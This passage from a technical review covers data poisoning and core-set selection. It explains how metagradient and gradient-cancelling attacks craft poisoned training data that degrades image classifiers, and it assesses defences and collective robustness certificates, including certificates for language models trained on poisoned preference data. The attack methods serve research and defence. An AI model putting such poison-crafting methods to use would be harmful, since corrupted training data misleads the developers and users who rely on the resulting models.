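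The threshold applies to reaching one particular model exactly, and an attack can do a lot of damage without reaching that model. In the CIFAR-10 experiment, the estimated threshold for the bad model was 1.29 poisoned images per clean one. With only 0.03 per clean image, Gradient Cancelling lowered accuracy by 13.7 points, compared with 21.7 points for the bad model. The 1.29 estimate uses the two-class formula, which Lu and colleagues found more informative in practice. The limit they prove for ten classes is about four times lower.

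Attackers can also make the task easier by aiming for a less confident bad model. When Lu and colleagues halved the parameter values of the bad model for digits, its predictions stayed the same, but 3% poison lowered logistic regression's accuracy by 44 points instead of 23.

### Differentiating through training

Gradient Cancelling depends on choosing a suitable bad model, and retraining is not guaranteed to end up near it. Engstrom and colleagues return to the original bilevel problem and use metagradients, in this case the gradients of the trained model's validation loss with respect to the poison's pixels and labels.

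Training is a long sequence of updates. Each one takes the current state (the parameters and whatever else the optimiser keeps track of) and some data, and computes the next state. The calculation goes through these updates in reverse:

1. Find how the validation loss depends on the final state.
2. For the last update, find how its result depends on the poison, and record this as one contribution to the metagradient.
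3. Find how the result of the same update depends on the state before it.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for each earlier update, then add up the contributions.

In the mean example, suppose each update moves θ halfway to the mean of the training data. Raising one of the ten numbers by δ raises the mean by δ/10, so each update adds δ/20 to θ, and every later update halves that addition. After three updates, the contributions are 0.05δ, 0.025δ and 0.0125δ, which total 0.0875δ. With more updates, the total approaches δ/10, the change given by the influence function. The metagradient also gives the correct change for a model trained for only three updates.

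The reverse pass needs every intermediate state, and storing them all takes too much space for a large model. Engstrom and colleagues' algorithm, REPLAY, stores a few and reruns parts of the training to recover the rest. For 1,024 updates, one setting stores roughly 20 states at a time and takes the equivalent of 11 training runs, while another stores about 64 and takes three. The reruns have to reproduce the original training exactly, so the data order and all other random choices must stay the same.

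### Metasmooth training

An exact metagradient can still be useless. When Engstrom and colleagues computed metagradients for ordinary training, the values were often infinite, and the metagradients generally didn't help improve the poison. They attribute this to the shape of the function that maps training data to validation loss. If that function is jagged, its slope at one point is a poor guide to the effect of a step large enough to be useful.

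Training is called metasmooth if its outcome responds steadily to changes in the data. Measuring this requires three models: one trained on the original images, one trained after 1,000 of them are changed by a small step in a random direction, and one trained after a second such step in the same direction. Each parameter scores 1 if the second step moved it the same way as the first, and −1 if the second step moved it the opposite way. The overall score is the average of these scores, weighted by the size of each parameter's net change over both steps. If one parameter moves by +3 and then +2, and another by +2 and then −1, the weights are 5 and 1, and the score is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67.

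Standard training scored poorly on smoothness. Widening the network and scaling down its final output both raised the score. So did placing batch normalisation, which rescales the values inside a network, before the activation functions instead of after them. For the poisoning experiment, Engstrom and colleagues also replaced max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each patch of an image, with averaging. The smoothest versions were nearly as accurate as the most accurate ones. The score also predicted how far an attack using metagradients could raise the validation loss.

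### The attack on CIFAR-10

Engstrom and colleagues split the 60,000 CIFAR-10 images into 40,000 for training, 10,000 for validation and 10,000 for testing. The attacker could replace 1,000 of the training images. The poison started as unaltered images and changed over many rounds.

In each round, the attack trained a new network from a random initialization and computed the metagradient of the loss on a random batch of validation images. Because influence adds up over test examples, a random batch gives an unbiased estimate of the metagradient for the whole validation set. The attack then moved every pixel a small fixed distance in the direction that raised the loss, and adjusted the labels in the same way. Finally, it returned the pixels to the valid range and made the labels valid probabilities, which could be split between classes.

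The attack lowered test accuracy from 92.4% to 78%, which is about 1,440 extra mistakes on the 10,000 test images. Earlier attackers had struggled to lower accuracy by even one percentage point for each percent of the data they controlled. This attack lowered it by nearly six points for each percent. For comparison, a single-layer network trained on clean data reaches 83%.

An attacker usually can't choose how the victim trains, so Engstrom and colleagues also added the finished poison to the training data of a standard version of the network, without the changes that make training smooth. Accuracy fell from 92.8% to 82.6%, about 70% of the drop seen with the smooth version. The poison therefore works without metasmooth training, but this test doesn't establish how well it would work on a very different architecture.

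The attacker in this experiment has a lot of information: the full training set, the learning algorithm and 10,000 validation images. The poisoned images also don't need to look natural, unlike those in Koh and Liang's attack, so a person looking through the data might notice them.

### Why Gradient Cancelling did so much worse in this comparison

When Engstrom and colleagues ran Gradient Cancelling in the same experiment, it lowered accuracy by less than one point. Lu and colleagues had reported a drop of 13.7 points on CIFAR-10 with a similar budget. Engstrom and colleagues attributed the difference to their requirement that poisons be valid images, with every pixel between 0 and 1.

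In the one-parameter example, the attacker needed 0.19 poisoned examples per clean one when poisoned features could be any size, but 1.11 when they could be no larger than the clean features. Similarly, pixels outside the valid range let a few poisoned images produce very large gradients.

But the limit may not explain the entire gap. Lu and colleagues tested the effect of clipping the poison to the range of the clean data, though only on handwritten digits. With 3% poison, clipping reduced the damage to logistic regression from 22.8 to 11.3 points and the damage to a convolutional network from 9.6 to 5.9. Those reductions are 39% to 51%, whereas the gap on CIFAR-10 is over 90%. The two CIFAR-10 experiments also used different networks. The metagradient attack could change labels, while Lu and colleagues changed only the images, which may account for some of its advantage.

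### Attacks that change every training image

Some much larger drops in accuracy come from experiments in which the attacker may alter the entire training set. Fowl and colleagues published attacks of this kind in 2021, including the one in *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons*. The purpose is usually to protect people who publish photographs, who slightly alter all of them so that any model trained on them performs poorly. Radiya-Dixit and colleagues have criticised this line of work for giving people "a false sense of security".

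These results aren't comparable with the ones above, because no clean data is left to outweigh the poison. In the mean example, raising all ten numbers by 1 raises θ by 1, but raising only one of them raises θ by 0.1. Gradient matching, which Fowl and colleagues used on whole training sets, was much less effective when Lu and colleagues added its poison to clean data. It lowered accuracy by only 9.8 points even when half of the combined data was poison (see the earlier table). Gradient matching usually aligns the direction of the poison's gradient but not its length, so the poison may fail to cancel the gradient of the clean data.

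### How the defences did

Engstrom and colleagues did not test their attack against any defence. Lu and colleagues tested Gradient Cancelling on digits against several defences that removed or countered suspicious examples. The table gives the loss of accuracy, in percentage points, with 3% poison.

| Model and poison | No defence | Influence defence | SEVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 22.8 | 22.0 | 12.8 |
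| Logistic regression, clipped poison | 11.3 | 11.2 | 9.7 |
| Convolutional network | 9.6 | 8.6 | 5.6 |
| Convolutional network, clipped poison | 5.9 | 5.6 | 4.4 |

The influence defence, which removes the examples with the highest influence-function scores, barely helped. This is possibly because it scores examples one at a time, so poisons that can replace each other need not have high scores.

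SEVER did better, perhaps because it looks for a direction in which a group of gradients is unusually large, and coordinated poison tends to produce such a direction. It recovered 10 of the 22.8 points that logistic regression had lost to unclipped poison, but only 1.6 of the 11.3 lost to clipped poison, which stays within the normal range of the data.

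## Certifying how many test predictions one poisoning can change

Researchers tested SEVER and the other defences in the previous section against particular attacks, so a different attack might still succeed. A certificate is a proof that covers every attack within a poison budget. Most certificates against poisoning deal with one test prediction at a time. A collective certificate limits how many predictions one poisoning can change, and it can often guarantee that more predictions stay unchanged than separate certificates can.

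### Certificates for single predictions

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) splits the training data into separate parts, trains a model on each part, and has the models vote on every test example. Adding or deleting one training example changes only one part, and therefore at most one vote per test example. In the worst case, that vote moves from the winning label to the runner-up, which narrows the gap by two. If the winner has 30 votes and the runner-up 15, seven such moves leave the winner ahead by 23 to 22, so the prediction is certified against up to seven additions or deletions. Altering an example counts as two changes, a deletion and an addition, because they may affect different parts.

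The proof holds for any poison because it assumes the attacker fully controls every sub-model whose training data changes. This worst-case assumption makes the guarantee weak on harder tasks. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, Levine and Feizi could certify half of the test images against at most nine additions or deletions.

### Why single certificates understate safety

To find out how many of 10,000 test predictions would survive an attack, a developer can count the ones that have certificates. This count is valid but too low, because each certificate assumes that the attacker uses the whole budget on that one prediction. Sabanayagam, Gosch and colleagues (2024) point out in *Exact Certification of (Graph) Neural Networks Against Label Poisoning* that a developer usually trains a model once and then evaluates it, so the attacker has to choose one poisoning for all the test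 examples.

Let d(t, P) be 1 if the poisoning P changes the prediction on test example t, and 0 if it doesn't. For any target set T,

max over P of [sum of d(t, P) over T] ≤ sum over T of [max over P of d(t, P)]

On the left side, the attacker must use one poisoning for the whole set, while on the right side the attacker can use a different one for each member, as in the mean example, where each test point had its own worst deletion. The two sides are equal only if a single poisoning is worst for every member.

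In *On Collective Robustness of Bagging Against Data Poisoning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) illustrate the gap with three sub-models that vote on three test examples. Each example gets two correct votes, from a different pair of sub-models each time. The attacker can corrupt one sub-model.

| Test example | Vote of A | Vote of B | Vote of C | Corrupt A | Corrupt B | Corrupt C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
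| 1 | right | right | wrong | broken | broken | safe |
| 2 | right | wrong | right | broken | safe | broken |
| 3 | wrong | right | right | safe | broken | broken |

The attacker can break any example they choose, so certificates for single predictions guarantee none of the three. But whichever sub-model the attacker corrupts, one example stays correct, because that sub-model was already wrong on it and the other two still outvote it. The collective certificate therefore guarantees one correct prediction. If the attacker could corrupt two sub-models, all three examples would break at once, and neither kind of certificate would guarantee any correct predictions.

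The guarantee does not identify which test predictions will stay correct under poisoning. *Run-Off Election* (Rezaei, Banihashem and colleagues, 2023) describes this as certifying test accuracy without certifying any specific data point. This is enough for someone who cares about overall accuracy, but not for someone relying on one particular prediction.

### Nearest neighbours

The same reasoning also holds for attacks on a trained model. Schuchardt, Bojchevski and colleagues (2021), in *Collective Robustness Certificates*, applied it to graph neural networks, where an attacker must use a single altered graph to change the predictions for many nodes.

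Jia, Liu and colleagues (2020) derived an early collective certificate for poisoning in *Certified Robustness of Nearest Neighbors against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*. It applies to radius nearest neighbours, a classifier that takes a majority vote among the labels of all training examples within a fixed distance of a test example. Jia, Liu and colleagues grouped test examples so that every member of a group has a different predicted label. A training example has only one label, so deleting it can remove a vote for the predicted label of at most one member of a group.

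Suppose an attacker can replace three training examples. The classifier correctly labels one test image a cat and another a dog, each by a margin of five votes over the runner-up. The attacker can change either prediction alone by replacing three examples that vote for the correct label with three that vote for the runner-up, which shifts the margin by six. To change both predictions, the attacker would have to delete at least two cat examples and two dog examples, even if all three new examples counted against both images. Those four deletions exceed the limit of three, so at least one prediction stays correct.

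The argument doesn't work for the more familiar k-nearest-neighbours classifier, which always counts the same number of neighbours. An attacker can push out a neighbour that supported the prediction by adding an example closer to the test image, without deleting anything.

A group can have no more members than there are labels, so the choice of groups matters. Jia and colleagues first set aside the test examples whose predictions are certain to stay correct and those whose predictions no grouping can guarantee, then group the rest. On handwritten digits with 1,000 poisoned training examples, this raised certified accuracy (the share of test predictions guaranteed to stay correct) by 15.1%. The method depends on nearby examples having similar labels, which is often untrue of raw images.

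### The attack as an integer program

Chen and colleagues extended collective certificates to bagging, which trains sub-models of any type on different subsamples of the data and takes a majority vote. As before, the attacker fully controls every sub-model trained on a poisoned example.

Finding the worst attack is then a matter of choosing which training examples to poison. Let Pᵢ be 1 if the attacker alters training example i, and 0 otherwise. The program is

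maximise the number of test predictions that change, subject to P₁ + P₂ + … + P_N ≤ budget

A choice of poisoned examples determines which sub-models the attacker controls. For each test example, the program then works out the most favourable vote for the attacker:

- The original label loses the votes of all the corrupted sub-models that chose it.
- A rival label gains the votes of all the corrupted sub-models that did not already choose it.

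The prediction changes if some rival now has more votes, or has the same number and wins the tie. If the largest number of changes is M, any one attack leaves all but at most M of the predictions the same. To certify accuracy instead, the program counts only predictions that were originally correct. The three-voter example has three attacks to compare, and each changes two predictions.

The solution is exact if one knows only the subsamples and the votes. But the number of possible attacks grows quickly, from about 2 million ways to corrupt five of 50 sub-models to 10 billion ways to corrupt ten. Chen and colleagues call the problem NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every case quickly. They argue this because the problem can be written as a binary integer linear program, but that doesn't by itself prove hardness, because easy problems can be written that way too. In practice, though,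 their solver could not finish within the time limit on either of the two image datasets they tried.

Their remedy is to split the test set into smaller groups, find the worst attack on each group, and add up the damage. By the inequality above, this total never understates the damage one attack could do, so the guarantee remains valid. Groups of one give the certificates for single predictions, and a single group containing the whole test set gives the exact answer. Splitting can lose the entire benefit of certifying predictions together. If examples 1 and 2 in the table form one group and example 3 another, the worst attacks break two predictions in the first group and one in the second, which leaves no guarantee.

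With a fixed time limit, the best group size is a compromise between large groups that the solver can't finish and small ones that leave out too much of the conflict between targets. For CIFAR-10 with 50 sub-models, the best size rose from 75 test images for small budgets to 200 for larger ones.

### Limiting how many sub-models one example can reach

Ordinary bagging is vulnerable to poisoning because it draws its subsamples at random. With 50 subsamples that each contain 2% of CIFAR-10, an image is in one subsample on average, but about two dozen images are in six or more. An attacker who picks five of those can reach over half of the sub-models and control every prediction, so no prediction can be certified against this attack.

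Hash bagging replaces the random draw with a hash function, a fixed rule that turns an example's contents into a number. To split the data into 50 parts, the method divides that number by 50 and uses the remainder to pick the part. An example's part depends only on its own contents, so adding poisoned examples cannot move clean ones to different parts. Each addition or deletion affects only one part, as in Levine and Feizi's method.

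The design also allows subsamples to overlap. Suppose a developer has six training examples and wants to train three sub-models on three examples each. One hash function splits the data into two halves, which become the first two subsamples, and a second hash function splits the data again to supply the third. Each example is in at most two subsamples, because it is in only one half of each split. Hashing also shrinks the integer program, which needs one variable per sub-model instead of one per training example. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, however, the guarantees were strongest when the subsamples did not overlap.

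Hashing mattered more than the collective certificate. On CIFAR-10 with 50 sub-models and the smallest budget tested, certificates for single predictions guaranteed 2,621 correct predictions with random subsamples. Adding the collective certificate raised this to 3,335, and switching to hashed subsamples instead raised it to 6,305. Using both gave 6,490. At twice that budget, random subsamples guaranteed no correct predictions.

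### How many predictions the certificates guarantee

The table gives the number of test predictions, out of 10,000, guaranteed to stay correct with 50 sub-models and hashed subsamples. The collective figures use a split test set. Fashion-MNIST is a collection of small pictures of clothing.

| Additions or deletions | CIFAR-10, single | CIFAR-10, collective | Fashion-MNIST, single | Fashion-MNIST, collective |
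|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6,996 | 6,996 | 8,966 | 8,966 |
| 5 | 5,864 | 6,147 | 8,635 | 8,716 |
| 10 | 4,705 | 5,113 | 8,246 | 8,385 |
| 15 | 3,339 | 3,733 | 7,700 | 7,892 |
| 20 | 1,961 | 2,234 | 6,943 | 7,150 |
| 25 | 39 | 39 | 308 | 308 |

With ten changes to the CIFAR-10 training data, the collective certificate guarantees 408 more correct predictions, lowering the upper bound on lost correct predictions by 18%, from 2,291 to 1,883. When Chen and colleagues ran the program on the whole test set at once, it guaranteed only 4,848 correct predictions, because the solver ran out of time and returned a looser bound.

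The solver could find the exact answer for simpler problems. On a dataset for predicting whether electricity prices will rise or fall, with 20 sub-models and two changes, the collective certificate lowered the maximum number of correct predictions that could be lost from 118 to 76.

The proportional gain usually shrinks as the budget grows. An attacker with a large budget can choose from many more combinations of sub-models, and one of those combinations is likely to change most of the vulnerable predictions at once. Once the attacker controls half of the sub-models, almost no predictions can be guaranteed.

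These guarantees require giving up a lot of clean accuracy. Each of the 50 sub-models is trained on only about 1,000 images, and without any attack the ensemble classifies 70% of the CIFAR-10 test images correctly. The undefended network that Engstrom and colleagues attacked, which was a different type, reached 78% even after they had poisoned 1,000 of its training images. The ensemble is 90% accurate on Fashion-MNIST, where a small sample is enough to learn most of the task.

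Using more sub-models protects against larger poisoning budgets but lowers clean accuracy further. With 100 sub-models, the CIFAR-10 ensemble makes 6,254 correct predictions without poisoning. It guarantees fewer correct predictions than the ensemble of 50 after ten changes (4,841 against 5,113), but far more after 25 (2,635 against 39).

### Modelling the training itself

Certificates for ensembles are computed as if one poisoned example gave the attacker control of a sub-model, even if the example would hardly affect it in practice. Sabanayagam and colleagues avoid this assumption by working out how the poisoning would affect the trained model. Their certificate covers attacks that change only the labels of training examples.

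One method for certifying neural networks against flipped training labels uses the fact that an extremely wide network, trained with a suitable loss, makes the same predictions as a support vector machine. Training a support vector machine is a convex problem, so the method can replace the training step with the conditions that hold at its minimum. This turns the bilevel problem of choosing which labels to flip and then training on them into a single integer program. A collective version searches for the one set of flipped labels that changes the most test predictions.

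The certificate is exact for an infinitely wide network, so it can also be used to find the worst attack. In a small social network of karate club members, flipping one label could cut a graph neural network's accuracy by 50%. The certificate also holds with high probability for finite networks that are wide enough. The program grows with the number of labelled examples, so Sabanayagam and colleagues tested it on graphs with few labelled nodes. On all their datasets, additional label flips at intermediate budgets hardly reduced the certified accuracy of most types of network.

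### Language generation

*Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models* (2025) applies collective certificates to models that adapt to a new task from a few examples. It still deals with classification, where a prediction is one label from a short list. A language model instead produces a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and changing one token can change all the later ones.

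Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, split the training data into parts and let the resulting language models vote on every token. They distinguish stability, a guarantee that the poison cannot change the output at all, from validity, a guarantee that it cannot produce a particular harmful output. Their collective certificate uses an integer program adapted from Chen and colleagues and considers 100 prompts at a time. In their example, a user responds to bad advice by asking whether the model is sure, so the attacker has to poison the second answer too, with the same budget.

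They tested this on three small models, training 20 sub-models of each on human preferences between pairs of responses. The table shows how often the first token of Gemma2-2B's response was certain to stay the same. The last column uses the method of Rezaei and colleagues, which certifies single predictions but adds a second vote between the two leading candidates.

| Changes to the training data | Single | Collective | Single, with run-off vote |
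|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86.3% | 88.4% | 100% |
| 3 | 66.2% | 72.9% | 98.9% |
| 5 | 45.2% | 54.4% | 90.6% |
| 7 | 26.8% | 31.6% | 72.5% |
| 9 | 9.6% | 9.4% | 42.4% |

The collective certificate gained up to 9 percentage points on this model but less than 3 on the other two. A better voting rule helped much more. With nine changes, the collective figure is slightly below the figure for single certificates. The inequality rules this out if both use the same votes, so the two rows probably come from somewhat different prompts or responses.

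The reported gains for validity are far larger, and harder to believe. With nine changes, collective certification raised the share of Gemma2-2B prompts whose first token could not become the harmful one from 26.2% to 95.5%. But an attacker who controls nine of 20 sub-models has little need to choose them carefully. Suppose 13 sub-models vote for a safe token and the other seven each vote for a different harmless one. Controlling seven of those 13 is enough to make the harmful token win by 7 votes to 6, and about nine in ten random selections of nine sub-models would also succeed. Certificates for single prompts left about a third of the prompts open to an attack with seven changes. One attack with nine changes should therefore break many of those prompts together, but the collective result implies that it could break less than 5% of all prompts.

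The formula printed in the paper also conflicts with the accompanying theorem and proof. It computes the largest share of prompts that an attack can break, but this is used in the theorem as the share that survive. It also lets the attacker use only sub-models that already vote for the harmful token, although according to the proof these are the ones that are no use to an attacker. The experiments may have used a correct version, but the validity results need an independent check.

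### What the guarantees depend on

All the ensemble certificates require reproducible training, because a proof about the votes in one run does not apply to a run with different votes. Levine and Feizi therefore sort the examples in each part before training and fix the random seed, so that the same data always produces the same sub-model.

The budgets are small compared with those in published attacks. Ten additions are 0.02% of the CIFAR-10 training set, whereas the subpopulation attacks of Jagielski and colleagues used about 0.5%. Attacks that exceed the certified budgets may still fail, because real poison seldom gives an attacker complete control of a sub-model. In tests by Ghitu and Wicker, an attack that altered 10% of the preference data succeeded up to 49% of the time on a single model but less than 6% of the time on an ensemble of 20.

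Larger ensembles also take more computation to run, since every sub-model has to process every input. Ghitu and Wicker trained 500 sub-models to choose software tools for an assistant. For the median response, they certified that poisoning up to about 0.5% of the data could not cause the assistant to choose a wrong tool. On one graphics processor, a response took 150 seconds instead of 0.3. Running the sub-models in parallel would remove the delay but require more hardware.

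Finally, a collective certificate applies only to the test set used to compute it, and one computed for a representative sample may not protect a subpopulation. With ten changes to the CIFAR-10 data, up to 1,883 correct predictions could become wrong. The test set has only 1,000 images of each class, so the guarantee allows most of those errors to fall on one or two classes. A developer worried about a particular class can run the program on that class alone, which assumes the attacker uses the whole budget against it.

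## Choosing a core set by its effect on the full data's loss

Someone choosing a core set, unlike an indiscriminate attacker, wants to keep the loss low on a representative target set, which is often the full training data.

### What a core set has to guarantee

A core set is a small subset of the training data, usually with a weight on each example, that can replace the full data in training. The strictest definition requires its weighted loss L_C to stay close to the full data's loss L whatever the model's parameters are:

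|L_C(θ) − L(θ)| ≤ ε L(θ) for every θ

A model trained on such a core set has a loss on the full data of at most (1 + ε)/(1 − ε) times the lowest possible. When ε is 0.1, its loss is at most 22% above the lowest possible. In the mean-estimation example, with eight 0s and two 10s, a core set of one 0 with a weight of 8 and one 10 with a weight of 2 satisfies the definition with ε = 0.

Researchers can build core sets like this for simple models, such as logistic regression and k-means clustering. For a neural network, matching the loss at every θ would take a very large core set (Zhou, Pi and colleagues, 2022, *Probabilistic Bilevel Coreset Selection*). In *Data Summarization via Bilevel Optimization*, Borsos, Mutný and colleagues (2021) therefore require only that a model trained on the core set has a low loss on the full data.

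The two requirements differ even when the training data are just the numbers 0, 2 and 4. Training on the 2 alone gives θ = 2, the same as training on all three. At that θ, the full data's loss is 4, but the core set's loss is 0 whatever weight the 2 gets, so the core set fails the strict definition for any ε below 1. The weaker requirement accepts core sets like this one, which is one reason it allows much smaller core sets.

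### Why influence is a poor guide to what to keep

Removing an example shows whether the model needs it when all the other data is present, but the examples in a core set have to be enough by themselves. The difference is clear when the data contains duplicates. The table uses all ten numbers in the mean example as the target set and shows how much their total loss rises above its minimum of 80.

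| Removed | New θ | Rise in total loss |
|---|---|---|
| One 0 | 2.22 | 0.25 |
| One 10 | 1.11 | 3.95 |
| Both 10s | 0 | 20 |
| All eight 0s | 10 | 320 |

Each 0 has little influence on its own, because seven copies remain when one is removed. But leaving out every 0 raises the loss more than anything else in the table, so the core set must keep at least one. Ranking the numbers by influence and keeping the top two would select both 10s, the worst possible pair, with a total loss of 400. Two 0s would give a loss of 100, and one of each would give 125, or 80 with the right weights.

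The influence function also gives every example a score of zero, because the full model already minimises the total loss. With a separate validation set as the target, the scores would no longer all be zero. But identical examples would still have identical scores, so a ranking would tend to keep all the copies or none of them.

### Adding one point at a time

Borsos, Mutný and Krause (2020), in *Coresets via Bilevel Optimization for Continual Learning and Streaming*, write the weaker requirement as an optimisation problem:

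minimise L(θ(w)) over w, where θ(w) minimises w₁ℓ₁(θ) + … + wₙℓₙ(θ)

Here ℓᵢ is the loss on training example i, and wᵢ is its nonnegative weight. At most m weights can be nonzero, and the examples with nonzero weights form the core set. The problem has the same bilevel form as indiscriminate poisoning, except that the outer loss is minimized.

A common way to get few non-zero weights is to penalise their sum. That fails here, because halving every weight satisfies the penalty without changing the trained model. Another option is to add points greedily, trying out every candidate and keeping the one that lowers the outer loss the most. But each trial means solving for the best weights again, which is impractical for a large model. Borsos and colleagues' algorithm uses gradients instead of trials:

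1. Start with one randomly chosen training example, with a weight of 1.
2. Adjust the weights of the chosen examples by gradient descent on the full data's loss, retraining the model on the weighted core set at each step.
3. Score every training example with the formula below, and add the one with the highest score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the core set has m examples.

The score of example k is

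∇ℓ_k(θ)ᵀ H_C⁻¹ ∇L(θ)

where θ is the model trained on the current core set and H_C is the Hessian of the core set's weighted loss. This is the influence function again, with the full training data as the target set. Borsos and colleagues prove that, if the inner loss is strictly convex and twice differentiable, the rule picks the example with the greatest influence on the outer loss, given the points already chosen. A positive score here means that adding the example should lower the loss. Because the gradients and the Hessian come from the core-set model, which usually hasn't minimised the full data's loss, the scores are no longer all zero.

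In the mean example, suppose the algorithm starts with a 0. The table shows a simpler version that gives every chosen point the same weight.

| Core set | θ | Total loss on all ten numbers | Score for adding a 0 | Score for adding a 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 200 |
| 0, 10 | 5 | 125 | 75 | −75 |
| 0, 0, 10 | 3.33 | 88.9 | 14.8 | −29.6 |
| 0, 0, 0, 10 | 2.5 | 81.25 | 3.1 | −9.4 |
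| 0, 0, 0, 0, 10 | 2 | 80 | 0 | 0 |

The scores are only first-order estimates. The score for adding the first 10 is 200, but the loss can fall by at most 20, and with equal weights it rises at first. Step 2 of the full algorithm corrects this by reducing the weight of the 10 to a quarter of the weight of the 0, which gives θ = 2 with only two points.

### What re-scoring fixes, and what it costs

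After the first 10 joins the core set, the score of the other 10 drops from 200 to −75. Adding the top two examples by their original scores would give a core set of 0, 10 and 10, with a total loss of 189. Re-scoring after the first addition instead gives 0, 0 and 10, with a total loss of 88.9. The scores still come from a formula that treats influences as additive over training examples, but the algorithm relies on the formula for only one addition at a time.

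Duplicates can make greedy removal fail at its first step, but they are less of a problem when adding data. The first copy brings most of the benefit and the second brings little, so a greedy method can take one copy and then choose other examples. Mathematicians call a set function with such diminishing returns submodular. Moser, Shanbhag and colleagues (2025) explain in the survey *A Coreset Selection of Coreset Selection Literature* that, for such a function, greedy selection by actual gains achieves at least 63% of the best possible value.

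Borsos and colleagues prove a weaker version of this property for a closely related problem in linear regression, where the objective is the reduction in expected error. Greedy selection with equal weights achieves at least 1 − e^(−γ) of the best reduction, where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how close the problem is to having diminishing returns. This lower bound is 63% for γ = 1 and 39% for γ = 0.5. The method has no such guarantee for neural networks.

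Re-scoring does not help with examples that are useful only together. If a model needs both examples A and B to get something right, adding either one alone gains nothing, so a greedy method may never find the pair. This algorithm also does not remove a point after choosing it, although it can reduce the point's weight.

Re-scoring takes a lot of computation. For ResNet-18, approximating the gradient for a single adjustment of the weights took a minute on a graphics processor, and each new point needs many adjustments. Borsos and colleagues therefore choose the points with a simpler model, a kernel model that approximates an infinitely wide version of the network. It needs no more parameters than there are points in the core set, and each adjustment is 200 times faster. But the time grows with the cube of the core set's size. For a small convolutional network, choosing 100 of 1,000 images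 took 21 seconds, and choosing 400 took 187 seconds. They put the practical limit at about 500 points. The scores also measure influence in the kernel model, which may differ from influence in the network that someone later trains on the core set.

The 2021 paper presents faster variants that work directly on large networks. Borsos and colleagues report that they halved CIFAR-10, and cut a collection of house-number photographs to a third of its size, while losing less than 0.05% in test accuracy.

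### Remembering old tasks

A network trained on one task after another tends to forget the earlier ones. One remedy is a replay memory, a small store of old examples that the network keeps training on while it learns new tasks. Core sets of 100 or 200 points are well suited to this use.

Borsos and colleagues ran tests on three sequences of tasks. PermMNIST has ten tasks, each with the pixels of handwritten digits scrambled differently. SplitMNIST has five tasks with two digits each, and SplitCIFAR-10 splits the ten classes of CIFAR-10 in the same way. For each task, the selection method chose from 1,000 examples, and all the tasks seen so far shared a memory of 100 images (200 for CIFAR-10). As the number of tasks grew, each task's share of the memory had to shrink. Greedy selection makes this easy, because the points chosen first already form the smaller core set.

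To save time, they gave all the chosen points equal weight. The table shows the final test accuracy in percent, averaged over the tasks. iCaRL is an earlier continual-learning method with its own rule for selecting examples.

| Memory filled with | PermMNIST | SplitMNIST | SplitCIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random examples | 78.5 | 92.8 | 36.2 |
| Hardest examples | 76.8 | 89.6 | 28.1 |
| iCaRL's selection | 79.7 | 94.0 | 34.5 |
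| Core set | 79.3 | 95.9 | 37.6 |

The core set clearly outperformed random selection on SplitMNIST, but on SplitCIFAR-10 the 1.4-point gap between them was smaller than the variation across the five runs. Keeping the hardest examples was worse than random selection on all three datasets.

In the streaming experiments, data arrived in batches of 125 with no markers between tasks. The memory had ten slots, each holding a small core set. When a new batch created an extra slot, the algorithm merged two old slots by choosing a core set for their combined contents, using the loss on those contents as the outer loss. It also recorded how many original examples each slot represented and weighted the slots accordingly.

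The usual method for data streams is reservoir sampling, which keeps a random sample of everything seen so far. Core sets were slightly more accurate on handwritten digits, with 74.4% against 73.2% on PermMNIST and 92.6% against 90.7% on SplitMNIST, but they did not beat reservoir sampling on CIFAR-10.

The gains were much larger when the stream was unbalanced. Borsos and colleagues kept 200 examples from each of the first four tasks and 2,000 from the last. Reservoir sampling fills most of the memory with examples from the last task, and its accuracy on SplitMNIST was 80.6%, compared with 92.3% for the core set. On SplitCIFAR-10, the accuracies were 27.2% and 34.0%. A simpler method, reservoir sampling that uses the labels to balance the classes, achieved most of the gain, with 89.7% on SplitMNIST and 32.3% on SplitCIFAR-10.

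The small tasks benefited even though the outer loss in this experiment gives the large task more weight, probably because examples of the large task become redundant. Once the core set contains enough of them, adding more hardly lowers the loss, and examples from the small tasks start to score higher.

### Choosing all the points together

Zhou and colleagues criticise greedy selection for making its first choices when it has the least information. Their method starts by giving every training example the same probability of being in the core set. The probabilities can add up to at most K, the intended size of the core set. In each round, the method draws a random core set, trains a model on it, measures the loss on a batch of the target data, and adjusts the probabilities. It lowers the probability of the examples it drew and raises that of the others, by amounts that grow with the loss.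 Over many rounds, examples that tend to appear in low-loss core sets lose less probability than the rest, so they end up with higher probabilities after the method scales the total back to fit within K.

On average, these adjustments follow the slope of the expected loss. For a given example, the slope is the average loss of core sets that include it minus the average loss of core sets that don't. Saunshi and colleagues define influence the same way, but with success in place of loss. The likely subsets change from round to round.

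Duplicates show why that matters. Suppose a model gets a test example right if its core set contains at least one of two identical training examples, and the budget allows one of them on average. If each copy has a probability of 0.5, the model is right 75% of the time. A one-shot ranking cannot choose between the copies. But if random variation moves the probabilities to 0.6 and 0.4, the copies no longer have equal influence. Each copy's influence is the chance that the other is missing, so the likelier copy now has an influence of 0.6 and the other 0.4. The next adjustments therefore tend to widen the gap, until the method always keeps one copy and the model is always right. Zhou and colleagues found that most probabilities moved close to 0 or 1.

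The method needs only the loss of each trained model, not a Hessian or a gradient through the training process. Its running time depends little on the size of the core set because the number of rounds is fixed, whereas greedy selection solves another optimisation problem for every point it adds. The points in the core set are unweighted, and Zhou and colleagues found that weights were unnecessary for good results.

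They repeated the continual-learning experiments and added versions in which 20% of the labels were wrong or some classes were much rarer than others. The table gives accuracy in percent. On clean SplitMNIST, their figures for the older methods are slightly higher than those in the 2020 paper.

| Data | Random | Greedy core set | Probabilistic core set |
|---|---|---|---|
| SplitMNIST, clean | 93.7 | 96.5 | 98.2 |
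| SplitMNIST, wrong labels | 44.3 | 81.8 | 92.2 |
| SplitMNIST, rare classes | 53.3 | 84.6 | 94.3 |
| SplitCIFAR-10, clean | 36.2 | 37.6 | 39.1 |
| SplitCIFAR-10, wrong labels | 15.8 | 24.2 | 31.2 |
| SplitCIFAR-10, rare classes | 20.5 | 31.3 | 35.3 |

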